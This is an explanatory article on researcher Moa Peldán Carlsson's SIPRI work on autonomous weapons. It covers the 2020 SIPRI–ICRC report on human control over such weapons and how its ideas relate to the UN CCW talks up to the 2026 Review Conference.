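# Moa Peldán Carlsson on limits to autonomy in weapon systems and military AI

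## Who is Moa Peldán Carlsson, and what did she write about military AI?

Moa Peldán Carlsson worked in 2019 and 2020 as a research assistant at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. She wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by states with nuclear weapons. She co-wrote two research reports, a section of SIPRI's yearbook and a conference paper. SIPRI produced one of the reports, on the control that people must keep over autonomous weapons, with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Diplomats at the UN began discussing limits on such weapons in 2014 and are still doing so in late 2026.

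According to SIPRI's staff page *Moa Peldán Carlsson*, she has a bachelor's degree in political science from Uppsala University and also studied peace and conflict in Oslo and international security at Monash University in Melbourne. Her bachelor's thesis was about alternative paths for female empowerment in militarised societies. Before joining SIPRI, she was an intern at the Swedish national committee of UN Women and ran her own graphic design and communications company. SIPRI lists her areas of expertise as AI, robotics and cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, terrorism, gender, and securitisation theory, which studies how political actors turn an issue into a matter of security.

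Peldán Carlsson was at SIPRI "between 2019 and 2020", according to the author note in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the report with the ICRC. Her slides for a February 2020 talk, *Autonomous weapon systems and the impact on strategic stability* (Peldán Carlsson, 2020), still gave a SIPRI contact address. The author note, from June, uses the past tense, so she probably left in the first half of that year. Web searches under her name find no later work on these subjects.

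### Her works, and whose views they contain

Her name is on five texts about military AI. Two of them, a paper and a set of slides, come from a seminar that Brazil's foreign ministry and navy held at the Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro on 20 February 2020, to help delegations prepare for that year's UN meetings. Peldán Carlsson was SIPRI's only speaker on the programme. She sat on a panel with a lawyer from the US Department of Defense, a Chinese consular official and a Brazilian admiral, and asked whether autonomy in weapons could undermine strategic stability, meaning that no country has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons or to build up its nuclear forces. She developed the argument in the paper, which she wrote with Vincent Boulanin, a senior researcher at SIPRI. FUNAG, a foundation linked to the Brazilian foreign ministry, printed the paper and the slides in the proceedings,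 *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The paper cites a SIPRI volume from April 2020, so they must have finished it after the talk.

The other three texts came out in June 2020, as SIPRI (2020) announced in that month's newsletter. One was the report with the ICRC. Another, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), examined how AI could affect relations between nuclear-armed states. The third, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is a section of the SIPRI Yearbook 2020 in which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin described the UN talks during 2019.

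| Work | Date | Co-authors | Her place in the author order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides for the Rio seminar | 20 February 2020 | None | Sole author |
| Paper for the Rio seminar | 2020, after the talk | Vincent Boulanin | First of two, not alphabetical |
| Report with the ICRC on human control | June 2020 | Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac | Fourth of four, alphabetical |
| Report on AI and nuclear risk | June 2020 | Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su | Fifth of five, not alphabetical |
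| Yearbook section on the UN talks | June 2020 | Vincent Boulanin | First of two, not alphabetical |

The order of names is weak evidence about who did what. The names on the report with the ICRC are in alphabetical order, so her fourth place is no guide to her share of the work. In the yearbook section and the Rio paper, her name comes before Boulanin's, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that she did more of the drafting, although neither text lists who wrote which part. Her name comes last in the nuclear report, also out of alphabetical order, which suggests that she contributed less than her four colleagues.

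Even where Peldán Carlsson probably did the writing, the ideas may not have started with her. For example, the Rio paper argues that autonomy belongs to particular functions of a weapon, such as navigation or targeting, and that calling a whole weapon autonomous is misleading. For this it cites a study that Boulanin published with another SIPRI colleague in 2017, before she arrived. The paper is also presented as drawing on a SIPRI research project about AI and nuclear risk, and the slides direct the audience to that project's volumes. Most of the yearbook section records what governments argued in Geneva, so a position that appears there may be Russia's or Brazil's rather than either author's.

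Her job title also suggests this. In November 2019 SIPRI advertised for a research assistant in the same field, with Boulanin as the contact. Nothing shows that this was her post, but the duties give an idea of what such an assistant did. The advertisement, *Research Assistant, Emerging military and security technologies*, lists a weekly press review, support with data analysis, help with conferences and funding proposals, and contributions "upon request" to SIPRI's publications, which could mean anything from checking footnotes to writing a chapter.

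In both June reports, the authors take joint responsibility for the contents. In the report with the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues add that their views are not the official views of SIPRI, the ICRC or the three governments that funded the project. When SIPRI (2020) presented that report to the press on 2 June, it quoted Boulanin, Davison and Goussac but not Peldán Carlsson. This could be because she was junior or had already left, and it doesn't show how much she wrote. Views in a joint text are therefore best credited to all its authors. Only the slides are credited to her alone, and they consist of short bullet points.

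### What makes a weapon autonomous

SIPRI and the ICRC define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon attacks when its sensors register something that fits its target profile, a set of sensor readings such as heat, shape or speed, so it can select a target without weighing anything up. As Boulanin and colleagues explain, the environment therefore triggers the attack. The person who switches the weapon on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

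Weapons of this kind are decades old. Many warships carry a last line of defence against incoming missiles, such as the American Phalanx, a gun with its own radar. In automatic mode, the radar searches for objects approaching the ship at high speed, a computer works out whether their course is a threat, and the gun fires without a further order. An officer decides to turn the system on and can turn it off, but does not choose each target. It is built this way because a crew may have only seconds to react. Brazil, which wanted a new treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted this reasoning in a working paper of August 2020, which FUNAG reprinted. Its diplomats wrote that some functions must run autonomously when a missile is on its way, but that autonomy in attack called for tighter limits.

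A remotely piloted drone is not an AWS under this definition, although it looks more like a robot than the ship's gun does. Its crew may sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watch its camera feed, choose the target and release the weapon. Specialists call this "human in the loop", meaning that a person directly controls the selection and attack of each target. With the ship's gun, a person is "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene while the weapon selects and attacks targets. The two kinds of weapon are easy to confuse, and SIPRI itself illustrated its press release about autonomous weapons with a photograph of a drone crew at an air base in Nevada.

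Some drones can also take off, follow a route and land by themselves. The Rio paper's point about functions applies here. An aircraft that steers itself while a person chooses its targets has autonomous navigation, but it becomes an AWS only when it also chooses the targets. States at the UN talks took a similar view in 2019, when they generally agreed to focus on the selection and engagement of targets.

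A weapon also doesn't need AI in the modern sense to count as autonomous. Many systems follow fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y". Machine learning, in which engineers train a system on large amounts of data, has made autonomous systems more capable. In the nuclear report, Boulanin and colleagues treat machine learning as the core of recent progress in AI, and they treat autonomy as a by-product. The report also covers military uses of AI other than firing weapons, such as detecting missile launches and sorting intelligence.

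Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe how India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, while Costa Rica and Peru found this too restrictive. Russia had argued in 2018 that the talks should be about future weapons with an advanced level of AI, not highly automated systems already in service. Russia's view would exclude a ship's missile-defence gun like the Phalanx, and India's probably would too, but the definition that SIPRI and the ICRC use includes it. Although a definition this broad cannot by itself separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, it does not go out of date with each advance in technology, and it lets lawyers and officers learn from how armed forces already handle such weapons.

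### Three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and it applies to the use of an AWS as it does to the use of a rifle. The people who use the weapon must obey the law and can be held responsible for breaking it. Boulanin and colleagues call these people "users", meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with the weapon. The three rules that matter most here are set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and are also part of customary law.

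- **Distinction.** The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only against combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker can expect it to harm civilians or civilian objects to a degree that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law sets no exchange rate between the two, so someone has to judge.
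- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate.

All three rules require knowledge of a particular target in particular surroundings. They are fairly easy to follow with a gun that defends a ship on the open sea, because few civilian objects there resemble an incoming missile. They are much harder to follow with the same degree of autonomy in a town, against vehicles or people, because the user has to make the required judgements without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike.

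### The treaty and the expert group

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on weapons are in its protocols, each covering a type of weapon. The fourth covers blinding lasers, and China has named it as a model for a short protocol on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 states parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

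In 2014 these states began informal meetings on autonomous weapons, known in UN documents as "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. In 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the discussions since 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin point out that the group is "open-ended", so every party to the CCW may take part, as may observer states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. The group cannot make law, but it agrees on recommendations and passes them to a meeting of the states parties. In November 2019 that meeting adopted eleven guiding principles that the group had recommended. Under the first two, IHL applies fully to these weapons, and people must retain responsibility for decisions on their use.

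Decisions in the CCW and the GGE require consensus, so a single state can block even minor proposals. In 2019 almost all states wanted the group to meet for 30 days over the following two years, but Russia alone insisted on 20, citing the convention's poor finances. The parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. The same rule shaped the result of the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document, and that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

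## What human control over autonomous weapons does the 2020 SIPRI and ICRC report call for?

Boulanin and colleagues say that in every attack with an autonomous weapon system, the user must be reasonably certain what effects the weapon will have, and must exercise judgement and intent so that a person decides to use force. To achieve this, they want armed forces to limit what the weapon can do, control the place where they use it, and keep it under the supervision of people who can step in.

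The report grew out of a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019, and the authors thank 29 people for taking part. The participants worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapon systems on land, at sea and in the air. They varied factors such as the presence of civilians, the target profile and the quality of the communication link, and found no single set of controls that suited every case. The authors then did further research but measured nothing, so the report is best read as organised expert opinion. Its ethical chapter draws largely on a 2018 ICRC report, and the ICRC had already called for supervision, predictability and operational limits.

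### Attacking without knowing the target

The 2020 report starts from the problem that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what it will strike, even if it never malfunctions. Neil Davison, who co-wrote the report, gives the landmine as an example in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). A mine may work reliably and predictably, going off every time something heavy enough presses on it, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it. A loitering weapon that circles until it detects a radar has the same problem. Its user knows what kind of signal will attract it, but not which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

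Lawyers disagree about when an attack of this kind begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On their view, users must make their legal judgements when they activate the weapon, and those judgements must stay valid for as long as it runs.

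This causes three difficulties in applying IHL. The first, which the report calls the numbers challenge, is that an AWS works on measurements, while proportionality is a matter of judgement. Statistics can help estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but they cannot determine whether that is too many.

The context challenge is that a target's legal status can change after engineers write the target profile, and the user's assumptions can go out of date between activation and strike. A house, for example, is a lawful target while enemy troops are using it, but may stop being one when they leave. The predictability challenge arises because attackers must limit the effects of their weapons, so they need to foresee those effects. Even a weapon with simple fixed rules is hard to predict in changing surroundings. If a weapon uses machine learning to adjust how it selects targets after activation,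 the user may not know how it will behave even in familiar surroundings.

### Does the law require a person to judge?

The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether technology could overcome these difficulties. Some thought it could, and they saw only technical limits on autonomy. In their view, the user has to do less during an attack as the weapon becomes more sophisticated. The authors cite a 2013 article by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher as an example of this approach. Others held that IHL obliges people to judge each attack in its context, however sophisticated the weapon. The authors cite a 2017 briefing by Maya Brehm, who was also one of the report's peer reviewers, for this view.

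In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina takes the position that the rule on proportionality obliges a person to weigh the lives at stake and answer for the decision. If the rule's only purpose were to prevent excessive harm to civilians, a machine that did so more often than soldiers do would satisfy it, but no improvement in the machine can discharge a person's duty. Defina adds that armed forces may have to design autonomous systems to run at human speed, so that people have time to intervene.

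Boulanin and colleagues call the two approaches "not wholly incompatible", because both accept the same kinds of control measure as a minimum. That agreement may not last, because one side sees the measures as a remedy for weak technology, to be relaxed as it improves, while the other sees them as permanent. Boulanin and colleagues lean towards permanence, since they describe the judgement that proportionality requires as "uniquely human". They also have some support from the opposing camp, as Schmitt and Thurnher are among the experts they cite for the point that statistical tools cannot replace a person's decision on proportionality.

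### The ethical and military arguments

Part of the ethical case is about results. An AWS is harder to justify if it puts civilians at greater risk because its user cannot predict what it will do. But a commander may feel obliged to use an AWS to keep soldiers out of danger, while the people who live nearby care most about their own safety. Results can also favour autonomy if a weapon harms fewer civilians than soldiers would.

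The argument from process is that a person must actually make the decision to kill, for reasons which that person can give and others can challenge. This applies regardless of how many people die. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a target profile treats people as data and removes the chance of mercy, since a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still choose not to. The longer the gap between activation and strike, the easier it becomes for users to feel that the machine is responsible, an effect known as the "moral buffer".

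Taken strictly, this argument would rule out almost every AWS, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles and drones. The authors acknowledge this but do not call for ruling out that many. They conclude that the concern is greatest when the targets are people, and that ethics may therefore require stricter limits than the law does.

Armed forces want control so that they can avoid hitting their own troops and fit each strike into a wider strategy. Military experts said at the UN talks that they saw no use for a weapon entirely beyond their control. These military reasons are a weaker safeguard than the legal and ethical arguments because they depend on what commanders want, and a force under pressure may decide that speed is worth some loss of control.

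### What better machine vision changes

Some of the report's technical claims are out of date. To show how little computers understood, the report reproduced a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank on a man who is weighing himself. Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision specialist, had used it in a 2012 blog post to explain why no program could grasp what was funny. General-purpose AI models can now explain such a joke. They can describe a scene, say what the people in it are probably doing, and suggest why. The ICRC's 2019 warning that a program trained on pictures of cats on chairs might mistake a chair for a cat is also dated. A small weapon may not be able to run the best models, and an enemy will try to fool it with decoys. Even so, the claim that machines cannot make sense of what they see is no longer a good general argument for human control.

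This weakens the military argument most, because that argument rested partly on how easily machines became confused. The context challenge also shrinks when the important facts are visible, as when a soldier raises a white flag. It remains for facts a camera cannot show, such as how much a bridge matters to a commander's plan or whether enemy troops will come back to an empty house. A weapon could get such facts from military databases, but it would then depend on someone keeping the databases up to date.

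Better machine perception might make users more confident that whatever the weapon hits will be a lawful target, which supports the view that technology will meet the legal challenges. Users still would not know whom the weapon will attack. The argument from process and the view that the law requires a person to judge never depended on poor machine vision, so both are as strong as they were in 2020.

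### Two requirements and how to meet them

To be reasonably certain about a weapon's effects, users must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee how the two will interact. They do not need to know the software in detail. To exercise judgement and intent, they must be able to influence what the weapon does in a specific attack. A weapon could meet one requirement and fail the other, for example if its effects were entirely predictable but its operator launched it on a computer's advice without thinking. The report does not define "reasonably" certain, so two lawyers could apply the test to the same weapon and disagree.

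Control measures are the practical means of meeting both requirements. Designers and users can limit the weapon so that it attacks only certain objects, stays in a fixed area, runs for a short time and shuts down if something goes wrong. They can also control the environment with fences, warnings or zones that civilian ships and aircraft must avoid. Human-machine interaction lets people watch the weapon, veto its attacks or switch it off. The authors expect almost every use to need all three kinds of measure.

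Armed forces already use all these measures, with mixed success. For example, fences and warning signs around anti-personnel mines did too little to protect civilians, and in 1997 states agreed on a treaty that bans the mines.

The UN expert group had listed several stages at which people can exercise control, from the first studies of a weapon to an assessment after its use. Boulanin and colleagues treat the attack itself as the decisive stage. Good design makes control possible, but a designer cannot know the circumstances of a particular attack. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm who took part in the workshop, now stresses what happens afterwards. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes him as saying that the biggest risk is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not whether a person or a machine decides.

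### A warship and a town

The right mix of measures depends on the weapon, the environment and the user. Under the report's criteria, a gun that defends a warship against missiles needs a very different mix from a weapon that searches for enemy fighters in a town.

| | Missile defence in a naval exclusion zone | Anti-personnel weapon in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Narrow target profile; a missile is always a military object | A person's status can change at any moment, for example through surrender |
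| Environment | Few civilians; the navy can warn ships and aircraft away | Many civilians; hard to observe and almost impossible to clear |
| User | Too slow to choose each target, but can switch the gun off | Can judge behaviour and context, given time and a clear view |
| Most important measures | Limits on targets and time; the exclusion zone | Close supervision, or a person who chooses each target |

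On the ship, a supervisor can do little in the seconds before a missile arrives, so control depends mostly on the other measures. In the town, those measures are not enough, because a fighter who is wounded or surrenders is no longer a lawful target but still gives the same sensor reading, such as body heat. People must therefore supervise the weapon closely or choose each target themselves, and if they choose each target, it is no longer an AWS. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* does not call for a ban on anti-personnel AWS, but its reasoning would allow very few uses of them in a town. Supervision also needs a working radio link, which an enemy may jam, so the weapon needs a fail-safe for when it loses contact.

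### How well can people supervise a machine?

People are bad at supervising machines, as the report points out. Operators who find a system reliable tend to stop watching it closely, especially if they have other work to do. Those who have seen it make mistakes may ignore it even when it is right. The report attributes the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people, to this kind of under-trust by the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis air-defence system.

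Even an operator who trusts the system to the right degree may not be able to take over in time after hours with nothing to do. The authors blame this problem for two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air-defence systems during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory recounts that the commander in charge asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

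The report argues that human supervision cannot be the only safeguard. It calls for fail-safe mechanisms, regular training, and several people with separate roles who check one another. It also notes that people pay more attention when they have an active task, such as searching for targets, and suggests that it might be better for humans to do the targeting whenever there is time.

This is a good answer for the warship, where the gun's safety depends mainly on measures other than supervision. It is less convincing for the town, where the framework relies on supervision because those other measures are weak. The report's own evidence shows that supervision is weak too, so it would be safer to conclude that a person should choose each target.

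The authors also cite a formula for how many people a team of robots needs, from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

Payloads are the equipment that the vehicles carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Three vehicles with two payloads each need 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 people.

This is a rule of thumb. Murphy and Burke illustrated their method with urban search and rescue robots, not weapons, so Boulanin and colleagues seem to overstate the evidence when they write that the two researchers "demonstrated" that an AWS needs several supervisors.

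Other studies suggest that far fewer people may be enough. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes research for the US military in which one person oversaw 100 ground and air robots. The formula would require 101 people even if the robots carried nothing. Moran's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (2025) reports that research led by Coventry University found that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving cars. But noticing that a vehicle is in trouble is easier than working out whether someone in a doorway is a fighter. The number of people needed depends on what they have to judge, which the formula does not take into account.

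### When approval is only a rubber stamp

Having a person approve each attack does not guarantee control either. Following work by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, the authors distinguish four arrangements, in which users choose every target themselves, pick from a list the system provides, approve a target the system has selected, or can only stop an attack. The last is plainly autonomous. But if users pick from the list or approve the target without thinking, the machine has in effect made the choice, and the authors describe such systems as AWS "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". Control depends on whether the person has enough time and information to say no. Someone who examines every target properly is still in control, even if they approve them all.

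Reporting on the war in Iran has raised this question about Maven, a US military platform that runs on Palantir's software and helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On that day, 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor recounts that press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while former officials say AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed and the people using them may have been unable to keep up. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the view of David Petraeus, a retired US general, that a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, however, so it is unclear how closely anyone checked the target. The 2020 report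 covered weapons and did not address separate software that helps people find targets, but its warning about rubber-stamping applies to both.

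## What part has the framework played in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

The UN's draft texts on autonomous weapons now contain limits much like those in the 2020 report, but the drafts cite no sources, and the ICRC and several campaign groups were promoting similar limits before the report came out. States still disagree about whether such limits should be binding. At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, they gave themselves until 2028 to work on an instrument and left that question open.

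### Agreement and disagreement in 2019

In their yearbook section, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe a group of states that agreed on principles but not on what to do about them. The GGE had drawn up ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on how people and machines should interact. Two others cover IHL and human responsibility. Under the rest, states should keep these weapons under a responsible chain of human command, review the legality of new weapons, guard against hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, and assess risks during design and testing. They should also consider whether the technology could help them obey the law, avoid describing machines as if they were people, and leave peaceful uses alone. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

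Under the new principle, the interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. The "quality and extent" of that interaction depend on the weapon and the circumstances. States could not agree on how much control people need to have, or at what stage. Austria, Brazil and Mexico also thought the debate paid too little attention to ethics, which in their view requires a person to take a direct part in decisions to use force.

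States were just as divided over whether they needed new law. Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with IHL, for example by applying force more precisely. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan feared that the weapons would undermine it. Many states saw national legal reviews of new weapons as a useful safeguard, but Austria pointed out that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so the reviews do not produce a common standard.

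States also disagreed about wording. Most spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement", the term in a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. Australia also disliked "control" because people could read it in contradictory ways. The GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the US delegation's insistence. The objection to "control" has some merit, since the word can mean anything from choosing each target to writing rules months in advance. But "judgement" is no more precise and requires less, because a commander can exercise judgement when launching a weapon and have no way to stop it afterwards.

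### Five recommendations, and a question left open

In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues tried to give these principles practical content. They recommend that states work out how measures for human control apply in practice and base any internationally agreed limits on those measures. States should also clarify where IHL already restricts autonomous weapons and where they need something new. Anything new should build on existing law and military practice, and would probably work best as limits on particular types of weapon and on how and where armed forces use them, along with requirements for supervision. The fifth recommendation is that governments consider human control when they research, develop and buy weapons, not only when they use them.

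The authors do not say whether the limits should be binding rules, standards or best practices. In the preface, Dan Smith, SIPRI's director, writes that the findings "do not pre-judge the policy responses" that states should choose. The authors do not explicitly say why, but two reasons are easy to see. They were writing for governments that disagreed about a treaty, and could hope to interest both camps in practical measures. They were also asking states to find the gaps in existing law, which it makes sense to do before deciding how to fill them. The drawback is that a government could accept the entire framework as best practice and then ignore it without breaking any law.

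The report had links to three diplomats who chaired parts of the talks. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who chaired the GGE in 2019, attended the Stockholm workshop that June. He also chaired the group's session in September 2020, three months after the report came out. The other two came from governments that, along with a third, paid for the project. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, and Julien Thoeni of Switzerland chaired the 2026 Review Conference. The report's ideas could have reached the talks through these links, but the links don't show that any chair took wording from it.

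### From the report to the UN drafts

Two publications built on this work in 2021. In May the ICRC called for new binding rules, which its report with SIPRI had not done. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. These proposals would turn the 2020 report's three types of control measure, on the weapon, the environment and human-machine interaction, into legal rules. In June, Boulanin, Goussac and their SIPRI colleague Laura Bruun published a study of what IHL already requires, the question raised for states in the third recommendation.

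By 2023, states agreed on parts of the framework. The GGE's 2023 report listed limits on targets, duration, geographical scope and scale among the measures states should take when necessary. The United States and several allies included similar limits in draft articles they submitted as a working paper. A state could therefore support the measures while opposing a treaty, a possibility the 2020 report had allowed for.

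At the end of 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the GGE the new task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In den Bosch did this through a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), can be compared with the three types of measure.

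| Measure in the 2020 report | Closest wording in the December 2025 draft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Limit types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements; no significant change to mission parameters without a person | The draft is more specific, and mentions real-time machine learning |
| Control of the environment | Keep the weapon within a "defined perimeter" and restrict it to "military objects" | No mention of warning civilians away or choosing places without them |
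| Human-machine interaction | A person assesses legal obligations; timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | No explicit duty to supervise the weapon during an attack |

The draft follows the report closely on the weapon itself and less so on the other two. Because of the words "and/or", a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour would satisfy that line even if nobody could stop it before then. That might be enough for a warship's missile defences, but not for a weapon used against people in a town. The measures are also worded as things that states "should" do, while several of the draft's other paragraphs are outright prohibitions.

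### Resemblance and influence

Some of the December draft's wording is close to that of Boulanin and colleagues. They wrote that a user must be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able "to limit them as required by IHL". The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". But both passages restate a duty attackers already have, so two groups of lawyers could have written them independently.

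The same caution applies to the wording about who is responsible. In September 2026, Robert in den Bosch spoke of personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack", which is almost exactly how the 2020 report defines users. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so both most likely drew on it.

The report's statement of its central problem, that users do not know what the weapon will strike, is better evidence of influence. Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group, quoted almost the same sentence in its comments on the July 2024 draft, but took it from the ICRC's 2021 position. The later drafts also repeat the phrase "duration, geographical scope", which is closer to the ICRC's position than to the 2020 report's "temporal and spatial limits". If the report influenced the talks, it was probably through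 its co-publisher, the ICRC, which attended them throughout.

The report built on existing ideas, citing work on human control by Article 36 from 2016, by the ICRC from 2018 and by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of scientists, from 2019. Richard Moyes of Article 36 took part in the workshop, so the report's authors also got ideas from campaigners. Even the ICRC does not always cite the report. The footnotes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) refer to the ICRC's later position paper and to UN documents, but not to the work with SIPRI.

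It seems most likely that the report helped to organise ideas that several groups shared, and that the ICRC then turned them into proposals for law. Its authors also stayed involved in the talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing by Goussac at the GGE's March 2026 session on how governments buy military AI, the subject of the report's fifth recommendation.

### How the wording changed

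The drafts became weaker on human control between 2024 and 2026, although not on every point. The November 2024 version prohibited using systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 (2025) praised the drafts for combining a duty to ensure such control with a ban on systems that lack it. The ban was gone by December 2025. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for it to be restored, and objected that the chair had deleted a line requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people who use it.

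That second line returned in another form in the draft of July 2026, which had a paragraph requiring the same four qualities in how the weapons operate. The ICRC welcomed the paragraph in its working paper on the draft. But the draft no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC wanted the restriction restored because such objects rarely become civilian. By contrast, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes, which is the context challenge from the 2020 report.

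By the last days of the September 2026 session, the phrase "human judgement and control" had become "control and human judgment", so that "human" describes only the judgement. States could agree on "human" and "control" only by separating the two words, seven years after the United States had "human control" taken out of the 2019 report. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control.

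The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls this "a significant diplomatic breakthrough". The group had its first common description of the weapons, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its operator.

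In den Bosch told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not what it was built for. According to a United Nations transcript, he drew the line between attacking a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation, and giving the weapon a class of objects and letting it decide which ones to attack. A weapon of the second kind remains within the description. This fits the 2020 report well, because a target profile describes a class of objects.

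Sari doubts that the description is precise enough. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the new wording requires only that they operate together. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a computer confirms it and a launcher fires, the parts that make up the "weapon" may change from one attack to the next. Sensors and software with only the potential to contribute to an attack might count too, and states might then have to review their legality as weapons. The 2020 report has a similar problem because its measures depend on someone being able to identify the weapon before limiting it.

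### Is existing law enough?

Türkiye argued against new law on the final day of the session. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control. The delegate added that some of the draft's rules come from treaties Türkiye has not joined, and that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

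This position is coherent, since IHL applies to every weapon, however new, and a state that has not accepted a rule has reason to refuse it when it reappears in a technical document. The 2020 report did not call for constant control either. The position's weakness is that states that consider the law sufficient disagree on what it requires. The experts at the 2019 workshop could not agree even on whether a person must judge each attack. Armed forces can't rely on existing law to settle the matter while that dispute is unresolved.

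States that want a treaty argue that they now have enough text to negotiate one. Brazil said so on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025, declaring them "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters. Human Rights Watch also considers the final report a sufficient foundation, though it does not reflect all the progress made (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

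The ICRC agrees but also wants to limit targets to those that are military by nature and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It thinks weapons that target people would pose a serious risk of breaking the law in almost any realistic combat, since soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police could adopt these weapons and that armed groups could obtain them. A ban goes further than the 2020 report did, but it fits that report's evidence on supervision better.

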